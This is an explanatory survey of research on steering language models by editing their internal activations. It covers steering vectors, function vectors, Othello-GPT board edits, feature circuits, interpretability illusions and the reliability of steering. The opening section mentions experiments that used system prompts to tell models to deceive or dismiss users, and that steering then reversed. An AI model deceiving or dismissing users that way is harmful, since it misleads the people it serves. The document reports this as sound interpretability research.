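Herbster and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3.6 with 27 billion, both well above the usual size for steering research. They used system prompts to instruct the models to deceive or dismiss the user. All three methods largely restored the wanted trait, but adding a fixed vector damaged general ability the most and made the models repeat themselves more in long conversations.

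Steering to a target also made the Llama model somewhat less capable when the trait was honesty, because ordinary text unrelated to honesty often fell near or below the boundary and received the full correction. The mirror method preserved ability better, as expected from its formula, because it barely moves a token just below the boundary.

### Steering along a curve

According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a straight push works when the model represents the concept along a straight line, but the days of the week lie on a circle. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe a way to follow the circle in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28 of 32. They then averaged the activations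 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven resulting points.

Imagine three of the days at (5, 0), (0, 5) and (−5, 0). Going from the first to the third in a straight line means moving through

(1 − t)(5, 0) + t(−5, 0)

as t rises from 0 to 1. Halfway along, the activation is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which resembles no day at all. The curved method moves through positions on the curve instead, here angles from 0° to 180°, and converts each position back into an activation. Halfway is 90°, or (0, 5), which is the day in between.

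Along the curve, the model's answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally gives. The total for weekdays was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the line, and across weekdays, months, letters and ages it was on average 2.8 times smaller on the curve. They also searched, without using the curve, for activations that would make the output pass through the days naturally, and the path they found was closer to the curve than to the line.

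Both paths end at the same activation, so the curve mainly helps someone who wants to stop partway. The curve also requires a concept with known values in a known order, such as weekdays or ages, which rules out concepts like honesty and sycophancy.

### Strength and the length of the activation

The strength of a given vector's effect depends on the length of the activation it is added to. Before attention or the neurons in a layer process an activation, the model rescales it to a roughly standard length. If an edit makes the activation longer, rescaling shrinks both the original content and the added vector. The table shows this for an activation of length 10 and a perpendicular vector, with their sum rescaled to length 10.

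| Length of added vector | Angle turned | Original content left after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 99.5% |
| 5 | 27° | 89% |
| 10 | 45° | 71% |
| 20 | 63° | 45% |
| 100 | 84° | 10% |

A vector of length 1 may be too small to change the answer. At length 100, the later layers receive little except the vector, so they have almost no information about the user's question. The useful range lies in between and depends on the model and layer, so strengths from different papers can't be compared directly.

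Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, found that strengths from about 0.3 to 1.0 were usable for Qwen3.5-0.8B, using a vector of length 1 for a concise persona. Replies averaged 209 characters at a strength of 0.1, 145 at 1.0 and 42 at 1.5, when many were fragments or empty. Internal measures of the concept kept improving or levelled off as the text got worse, so someone who tuned the strength by those measures alone would have chosen a setting that ruins the output.

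When Zhao spread the same total strength over several layers, replies became another 19 characters shorter on average, and the internal measures also moved further. But the vectors were not very specific, since those for other personas, such as "honest" and "skeptical", had 94–99% of the effect of the matching vector on the measures Zhao compared. Zhao attributes this to something the persona descriptions share. Each vector came from a single description, so the shared part was not subtracted out as it would be in a difference of means.

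### What predicts a good layer

Researchers usually choose which layer to edit by trying many, or take one near the middle. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether the logit lens could guide this choice with less computation. The lens applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer. For prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", Billa counted how often the lens ranked the right answer first at each layer. This takes one run per prompt and no training.

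In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the lens's accuracy was zero before layer 16 in all five groups of prompts. It rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, where steering also began to work. In four of the groups, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best effect a full search found. For geography, lens accuracy was highest at layer 25, but steering there gave almost none of the effect available at layer 22.

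Billa also steered the model from London towards Paris. With the vector added at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure at the middle layer, 13, did nothing. A trained probe would not have helped choose the layer, since it classified activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

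The lens also helped predict which concepts can be steered. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the rank correlation between a concept's highest lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

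Steering broader behaviours works best at earlier layers than the late ones Billa identified. Panickssery and colleagues got their largest effects around layer 13 of 32, and Herbster and colleagues got their largest effects on honesty around layer 26 of 80. In Billa's test on refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layer also worked. The difference may come from what each study measured. Billa mostly measured the immediate change in one token's probability, which favours layers where a vector can act directly on the final scores. A change in honesty or tone has to influence a whole answer, and an earlier edit can affect the computation in more layers.

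### Two routes to the output

A vector added to the residual stream is carried forward in the running total, and it can change the output in two ways. The direct route is through the final scoring step, and it doesn't require any later layer to process the vector. Suppose the stored vectors for "good" and "bad" are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the final activation is (0, 2). Both words score 2. If a steering vector of (1, 0) added at an earlier layer is still present, the final activation is (1, 2) instead, so "good" scores 5 and "bad" scores −1.

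Billa found that this route explains much of the success of steering towards single words. The score that a vector alone gave the target word had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect. The route also explains why adding the steering vector did almost nothing for odd and even numbers. The lens was right 27% of the time there, but the vector ranked the word "odd" only 13,440th.

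The indirect route goes through the later layers, whose attention and neurons take the edited stream as input and produce different outputs. Zhao traced this effect by comparing activations with and without the edit. Before the edited layer, they were necessarily identical. At that layer, the cosine between the change in the activation and the added vector was 0.62. It fell to 0.42 five layers later and to 0.18 at the last layer, so by then most of the change lay in other directions. Attention patterns changed only in layers after the edit.

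### Function vectors

The indirect route is easiest to see when the right output depends on the input. A prompt that lists "hot: cold, big: small" and ends with "fast:" leads a model to answer "slow", because it infers the task from the examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the signal that tells the model which task to do:

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of one task, such as antonyms, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
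2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
4. Repeat for every head, average the effects over many tasks and keep the heads that help most.
5. Add up those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the task's function vector.

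For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, ten of the 448 heads were enough to build the function vector. Todd and colleagues then gave the model a single word with no examples and added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given examples. Adding the average of the whole activation, instead of the chosen heads' outputs, raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%.

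Adding a fixed change to the final scores could not produce antonyms, because it would favour the same words whatever the question. Todd and colleagues give two further reasons to think that later layers use the vector to compute the answer. The effect dropped sharply when they added the vector in late layers, although a vector that acted directly on the scores should work there too. They also built substitute vectors that promoted the same top 100 tokens as the originals. The original antonym vector was 48.2% accurate, and its substitute was 4.8% accurate.

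Function vectors can, to some extent, be combined by arithmetic. For a list of countries, adding the vector for "copy the last item" to the one for "give the capital of the first item", and subtracting the one for "copy the first item", should make the model give the capital of the last country. This worked 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples. The same arithmetic for antonyms worked only 7% of the time.

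### Does steering recreate the model's own state?

A function vector comes from the model's own activity, so adding it might put the model in the state that real examples would have produced. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They used Qwen2.5-7B to turn verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English into Spanish, and for each they chose a setting where steering worked well.

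Every test began with a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers. Shih and colleagues measured how much an edit raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. They compared this with the gain from copying in the last token's activation from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. That gain counts as 1 in the table.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
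| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| *Comparison vectors as long as the function vector:* | | |
| Natural change for that prompt, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
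| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The "natural change" is the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at the edited layer. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length, they had almost no effect, and the correct prompt's own activation also had almost none. Effective steering therefore did not recreate the state that real examples produce at that layer and token.

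Llama responded only to the vector for its task. Qwen responded about as well to the other task's vector and to both kinds of natural change, but much less to a random direction. The comparison with other meaningful directions shows that Qwen's steering was not specific to the task, though it would have looked fairly specific if the only control had been a random vector.

Shih and colleagues next subtracted the added vector at a later layer. If the layers in between had already turned it into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. For all 14 vectors they tested, across four tasks, early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they delayed subtraction until layers 22–24 of 28 in Qwen or 18–25 of 32 in Llama. Comparison vectors could also affect the answer by those depths, so survival there is weak evidence that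 the model had stored the task. Together with Todd and colleagues' finding that late additions fail, this suggests that the vector has to stay in the stream while many layers process it.

The last test checked whether the vector represents something like "give the correct answer". The prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers then swapped the labels. A vector for correctness would have pushed towards the correct label in both arrangements, but neither model's vectors did. Qwen's pushed towards the second label whichever one was correct. Llama's pushed towards the first label when the second was correct, and had almost no effect otherwise. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels 93% of the time and Llama 70%.

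An edit can change the information a model uses in its computation. Shih and colleagues showed this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, which they fine-tuned to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. When they edited the model's internal record of this bit without changing the written text, the model applied the next move to the altered bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

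In the same model, under the first set of rules, an edit built like a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time. This edit was more than twice as large as the other edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the bit. The two edits had fairly similar success rates but changed the activation in quite different ways.

### Preference and utility

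Strong steering often produces broken text, and we can't tell from a garbled restaurant review whether the model still leaned towards praise. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, ACL 2026) therefore separates preference, which is how strongly the model favours the wanted kind of answer over its opposite, from utility, which is how likely it is to give a valid answer of either kind.

They take a pair of answers to the same prompt, one positive and one negative, to which the model gives probabilities P₊ and P₋. Then

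preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose the positive review has a probability of 0.03 and the negative one 0.01. Preference is 1.1 and utility is −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.008 and 0.0005, preference rises to 2.8 and utility falls to −4.8. The positive review is now much more likely relative to the negative one, but less likely than it was before steering.

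In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference rose in proportion to strength at first, then more slowly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a strength of zero and fell as strength moved away from zero in either direction. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they scaled up LoRA or ordinary weight changes at one layer, so the decline in utility isn't limited to steering vectors.

Their explanation is that normal activations occupy a limited region, and that the later layers handle an activation less reliably the further an edit takes it outside. They represent this with a factor D(m), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the strength m grows. Leaving out constants, preference follows αm × D(m), where α measures how well the vector matches the concept, and utility follows D(m) alone. One version of the factor is

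D(m) = 1 / √(1 + m²/100)

With α = 1, strengths of 2, 10, 30 and 100 give preferences of about 2, 7, 9.5 and 10, while D falls from 0.98 to 0.1. At high strengths, a further increase adds almost nothing to the preference but still reduces utility.

Curves of this kind usually explained more than 95% of the variation in the measurements. But each preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. The version of D above is also exactly the factor by which rescaling shrinks an activation of length 10 when a perpendicular vector of length m is added to it. Ordinary rescaling could therefore produce much the same curves without any special region of normal activations. The measure of utility is also narrow, because it counts only the two chosen answers as valid and treats a good review worded differently as a failure.

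Xu and colleagues used the distinction to design a training method, SPLIT, which rewards a gap between the two answers but also trains the model to keep both likely. On a 0-to-2 score combining concept, instruction-following and fluency, SPLIT's steering vectors reached 1.65 in both models. Vectors trained with RePS, the earlier preference method, scored 1.56 in Gemma and 1.64 in Qwen. RePS scored slightly higher than SPLIT for weight changes and LoRA in Gemma.

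## What does a successful edit show about how the model works?

If a model's answers become more honest after a researcher adds a vector labelled "honesty", the researcher might conclude that this direction can cause honest answers, that the model normally uses it to produce them, or that it stands for honesty. Each of these claims needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
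| The direction can cause the behaviour | Edit along it on new prompts, and compare with equally long edits in other directions | Other large pushes work just as well |
| The model normally uses the direction | Check that activations vary along it in ordinary text, then remove that variation or swap in the value from another text | The edit works by a route that ordinary text leaves idle |
| The direction means what its label says | Predict the effect in cases where rival labels disagree | The label fits the examples, but another fits more cases |

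Most steering experiments test only whether a direction can cause a behaviour. They can't settle the other two claims, because many vectors can have the same effect. If the later layers respond only to the first number in a two-number vector, adding (2, 0) and adding (2, 5) give identical outputs, so steering can't show which vector the model itself uses. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), this is a basic limit of steering at a single layer, even with full access to the model's internals. This limit may help explain why Shukla almost never found the matching SAE feature inside a steering vector.

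### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Some of the best evidence that an edit can change something a model uses comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, which gives it about 25 million parameters.

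Each token named a square, and nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memory of past games can't explain this, because another version trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on square C5 still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

A nonlinear probe could read the contents of a square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited it:

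1. Take an unfinished game and choose one square to change, for example from white to black.
2. At the latest move, adjust the activation by gradient descent so that the probe reports the changed board.
3. Run the next layer and repeat the adjustment, up to the last layer. Without this, information from earlier moves can partly undo the edit.
4. Count the legal moves on the changed board. If there are ten, take the model's ten most likely moves, and count both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

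In 1,000 test cases, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, when scored against the changed board. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the changed board, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen a game leading to those boards, so the edit must have changed something the model uses to work out legal moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a much simpler edit worked at least as well. Their linear probes classified discs as "mine" (the player to move) or "yours" (the opponent) instead of black or white. The edit added a probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer.

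| Change to the board | Errors with no edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The success of "mine" and "yours" shows why a label needs its own test. At any one move, "black or white" and "mine or yours" divide the discs into the same two groups, so an edit at that move can't show which labels are right. The labels differ over a whole game, because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Only "mine" and "yours" give directions that keep their meaning from turn to turn.

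Nanda and colleagues also traced how the model produces one of these directions, the one for "empty". Attention in the first layer passes on information about which squares players have used. The vector it passes on for a given square points almost opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86. Steering alone would not have provided this evidence that the model uses the direction when it runs normally.

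An edit can show that a model uses a representation without showing that it relies on it alone. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Editing the board still worked at that stage, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways to find legal moves, including simpler ones for nearly full boards.

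In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the internal representation of the board is a quirk of one small network. But edits are unusually easy to test in Othello, because the rules determine which moves are legal on every altered board. An edit meant to make a model 20% more honest is harder to test, because there is no exact standard for how the model should then behave.

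### Finding and removing the features behind a behaviour

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) started from a behaviour and searched for the SAE features it depends on. They trained SAEs for the attention output, neuron output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M.

For grammar, they compared pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", scoring the model by the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature's effect is the change in this score when the feature takes its level from the other sentence. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

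effect ≈ (level in the other sentence − level in this one) × gradient

If a feature's level is 1 for "teacher" and 4 for "teachers", and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit, the estimated change in the score is 1.5. Averaging this rate of increase, the gradient, at ten points between the two levels made the estimate more accurate. The features with the largest effects and the connections between them form the circuit.

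To check a circuit, the researchers fixed each part of the model outside it at that part's average value. Fewer than 100 parts preserved most of the model's performance, whereas preserving half took about 1,500 neurons. Because the edits used levels from real sentences and averages over them, they are better evidence of how the model normally works than adding a large vector.

The comparison with neurons somewhat overstates the features' advantage. The circuits also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors, each of which can hold a lot of unexplained information, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. One circuit that the researchers labelled by hand had 86 parts and accounted for only 21% of the performance. Arora and colleagues later explained nearly all of a similar preference in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons, so the features' advantage may not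 hold in general.

Marks and colleagues then used circuits to correct a classifier that was supposed to tell professors from nurses. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could learn to detect either one. In their method, called SHIFT, a person inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. They tested the method on balanced data, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

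| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The groups in the last column are male and female professors and male and female nurses. The fall in the gender column shows that the original classifier relied on the features that the person removed. The result also tests the labels, because the person chose the features using only examples in which gender and profession were perfectly correlated. It tests the labels only as a set, so a few could have been wrong. This matters because a single label can be misleading, as the mismatch between SAE labels and steering effects showed.

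### An edit that works by an unused route

An edit can change the output exactly as predicted and still not use the model's normal route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers swap part of an activation between two texts. If h is the present activation, h′ is the one from the other text and v is a direction of length 1, the swap gives

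h + (h′ · v − h · v)v

Their toy network copies a number x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and it computes the output as 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The second number is always 0, so x reaches the output only through the third. The table shows the output for an input of 1 when we swap in activation values from an input of 5.

| Direction of the swap | Hidden activation | Output |
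|---|---|---|
| No swap | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap gives the right output without changing the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output, but it is always zero in normal use. Swapping along a direction that combines the two uses the difference between the inputs in the first number to change the second, which then changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

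The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The neurons in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

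Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction among those neurons that would make the model prefer the wrong name, a technique called distributed alignment search. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed.

| Place of the edit | Swap along the direction | Same, without the ignored part | Swap everything there |
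|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The "ignored part" of the neuron direction is the part that the layer's output weights multiply to zero. It can't affect the model by itself, but removing it eliminated most of the direction's effect. For the residual stream direction, the ignored part is what the three main name-choosing heads ignore, and removing it changed the effect little. After replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, the researchers could still find a neuron direction, and it had a stronger effect. Finding a direction that works is therefore poor evidence that a layer has learned anything about the task.

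The same problem may affect attempts to edit facts. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but these also stopped working without the ignored part. This could explain why researchers in earlier work could change a fact by editing layers that didn't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the same test to the toy network's third number, which does carry the signal. Only part of the direction (0, 0, 1), namely (0, 0.4, 0.2), affects the output. Swapping along that part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction too.

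That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector short. Stretching it back to length 1 gives an output of 5, but then the misleading direction passes too, because its remaining part lies along the same line. Either way, the test can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in this network. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the neurons' output has 768 dimensions rather than one.

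Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the neuron edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the preference is a lot for one component, since several usually contribute to a task. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts for training each direction on a single pair, which makes it easy to find a direction that works only for that pair.

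The two groups disagree about the word "illusion", but both locate the name signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the layer's neurons normally carry much of it. Wu and colleagues object to the word on the grounds that the effect is a fact about the network's geometry. Because of this effect, a successful swap among neurons needs further checks before researchers conclude that those neurons hold the information.

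Most steering edits the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found no direction that leaves all later components unaffected. But adding a vector can cause a simpler version of the same problem. Because the edit doesn't depend on a difference between two texts, it can push directly along a direction that is normally inactive. This is a realistic worry because the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested worked only when they were dozens of times longer than the natural change.

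### Features that form a circle

The edits to Othello-GPT used one direction for each state of a square, but other features need more than one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE features with similar directions. In some of the groups from GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay on circles, in calendar order.

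A point on a circle has two coordinates, and we can't treat them as independent features. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0. Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into two independent features or into features that never occur together.

The researchers also tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 had the circles too, but it got only 8 weekday questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean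 a model can calculate with it.

A constant steering vector can't move every item one step around a circle. If the four stages of a cycle are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the step from the first to the second is (−1, 1). Adding that step to the third gives (−2, 1), which is far from the fourth.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

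They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle that separated early from late shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. In these causal tests, the circle worked as a representation of the seven days but not of the time between them.

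An edit at an earlier layer changes how to read the smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues achieved along the weekday curve by editing layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues edited layer 2 instead, the output hardly changed near each day and then switched quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, though they caution that researchers don't fully understand what such plateaus in the output mean. Weekdays are also separate by nature, so the result may not carry over to something continuous, such as colour.

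### One vector for four tasks

Circles are a fairly mild exception to the linear representation hypothesis, because a linear probe can still read them. Hewitt's two experiments from November 2026 challenge the hypothesis more directly, one for each of the two parts Olah named.

The first experiment tests "Intensity as Scaling", the idea that a longer vector means more of the same feature. Hewitt trained a single vector v and found four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding α₁v steers the model towards the first task alone, α₂v towards the second alone, and so on. One task is to write responses that another language model judges to be negative in sentiment. Hewitt chose this task because responses tend to be slightly positive by default. If scaling held for v, increasing the multiple would strengthen one behaviour instead of switching the model to a different task.

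Even if v were a mixture of four ordinary features, doubling its strength would double all four. Something later in the model would still have to respond to them nonlinearly for only one behaviour to appear.

The second experiment tests "Composition as Addition", the idea that adding two features' vectors represents both features together. Hewitt trained a vector v₁ for one task and v₂ for another. Each vector worked by itself, but v₁ + v₂ steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. If the idea were right, the sum should have produced a mixture of the first two.

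The hypothesis could still be right about how a model stores features, because these experiments measure what the model writes. Features might add and scale perfectly well in the residual stream, with later layers turning them into behaviour in a complicated way. If so, the hypothesis can't be used to predict what a vector will do at a new strength or in a new combination, which is what would make it useful for steering.

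Trained vectors are a fair test of the claim that every direction has one fixed effect, because a single counterexample refutes it, however it was found. The results are also a fair warning to people who steer with trained vectors. They are weaker evidence about the features a model forms on its own, because training can find directions the model never uses on ordinary text, though Hewitt would dispute this distinction.

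Evidence from ordinary activations is mixed. Olah illustrated scaling with an ambiguous reference to Monday, which should give a shorter "Monday" vector. Gupta and colleagues found something close to this with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the prompt became less certain, the activation moved along the line from one day to the centre of the circle, ending up 21% to 27% closer to the centre when the two days were equally likely. By contrast, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got an unexpected effect from suppressing three SAE features together, without training any vector to produce it. Hewitt also cites recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, that learned nonlinear, onion-like representations of position on their own.

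Some features may still be linear. Adding directions to Othello-GPT worked in nearly every test case, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The claim that all features are single directions is much harder to defend, and the circles alone refute it if models use them as Engels and colleagues found. Engels and colleagues still call the circles linear in a looser sense, since each lies in a plane within the activation space. Hewitt mainly objects to assuming linearity by default, especially in safety work, when a researcher could test the particular edit instead.

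## How consistent are the effects, and what else do they change?

A steering vector can work on average and still push many individual answers the wrong way. Suppose a vector changes a model's preference for the intended answer by +4, +3, +1, −1 and −2 on five questions. The average change is +1, but the preference moved the wrong way on two of the five questions. The averages that Panickssery and colleagues published for contrastive activation addition (CAA) don't show whether this happened.

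### Effects on single questions

Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to report how much the effect varies from one input to the next, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They applied CAA to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which ask about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to being changed or shut down.

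They scored each question by the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the scores. The slope is the question's "steerability". If the scores are −1, 0 and 1 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1. If the scores are 1, 0 and −1 instead, the slope is −1 and the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

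Some questions in every dataset had a negative slope, and in several datasets nearly half did. Questions about myopic reward, which had looked easy to steer in the averages of Panickssery and colleagues, tended to form two clusters instead of gathering around one typical value.

The answer format caused part of the variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters when they built the vectors, as CAA requires, but the models were still easier to steer when a particular letter stood for the behaviour, or when "Yes" rather than "No" did. The favoured letter was B for corrigibility and A for a dataset on whether the model knows it is a language model. Balancing keeps the letter out of the vector, but it doesn't make the model respond equally to the vector under both letters. The format explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but most of the variation in others remained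 unexplained.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, computing each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others. They built the vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction for or against the behaviour, or five worked examples.

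All seven types raised the average preference for the intended answer, but 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the type, moved in the opposite direction. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would push roughly half the questions each way, so a share of 50% gives no evidence of useful steering. The measure counts any fall in the logit difference, however small, so it doesn't show how many answers changed.

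More data of the same kind would probably not have helped. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 questions varied greatly with the choice of questions. Those computed from 200 to 500 were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.99) but still unreliable.

### Two predictors

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work, and both can be measured before steering the model.

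Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way in datasets where the differences between paired prompts agreed more closely in direction. For example, if two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0). Each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with that average, so the average describes them well. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the average describes them badly.

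The other predictor is how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues projected all the activations onto the line through the two averages and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of activations with and without the behaviour, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their spreads. If the averages lie at 1 and −1 and both spreads are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With spreads of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. The easily steered datasets had high values.

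Braun (2025) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of this work, that one constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. Tan and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that a dataset may treat as one behaviour what the model represents as several. Scattered differences would fit either explanation. Steerability had a rank correlation of 0.77 between Tan's two models, which suggests that it depends more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

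One possible remedy is to choose the layer to steer separately for each input. *Where to Steer* (2026) does this and reports an improvement on 13 of Tan's datasets with the same two models.

### Which behaviours steer well

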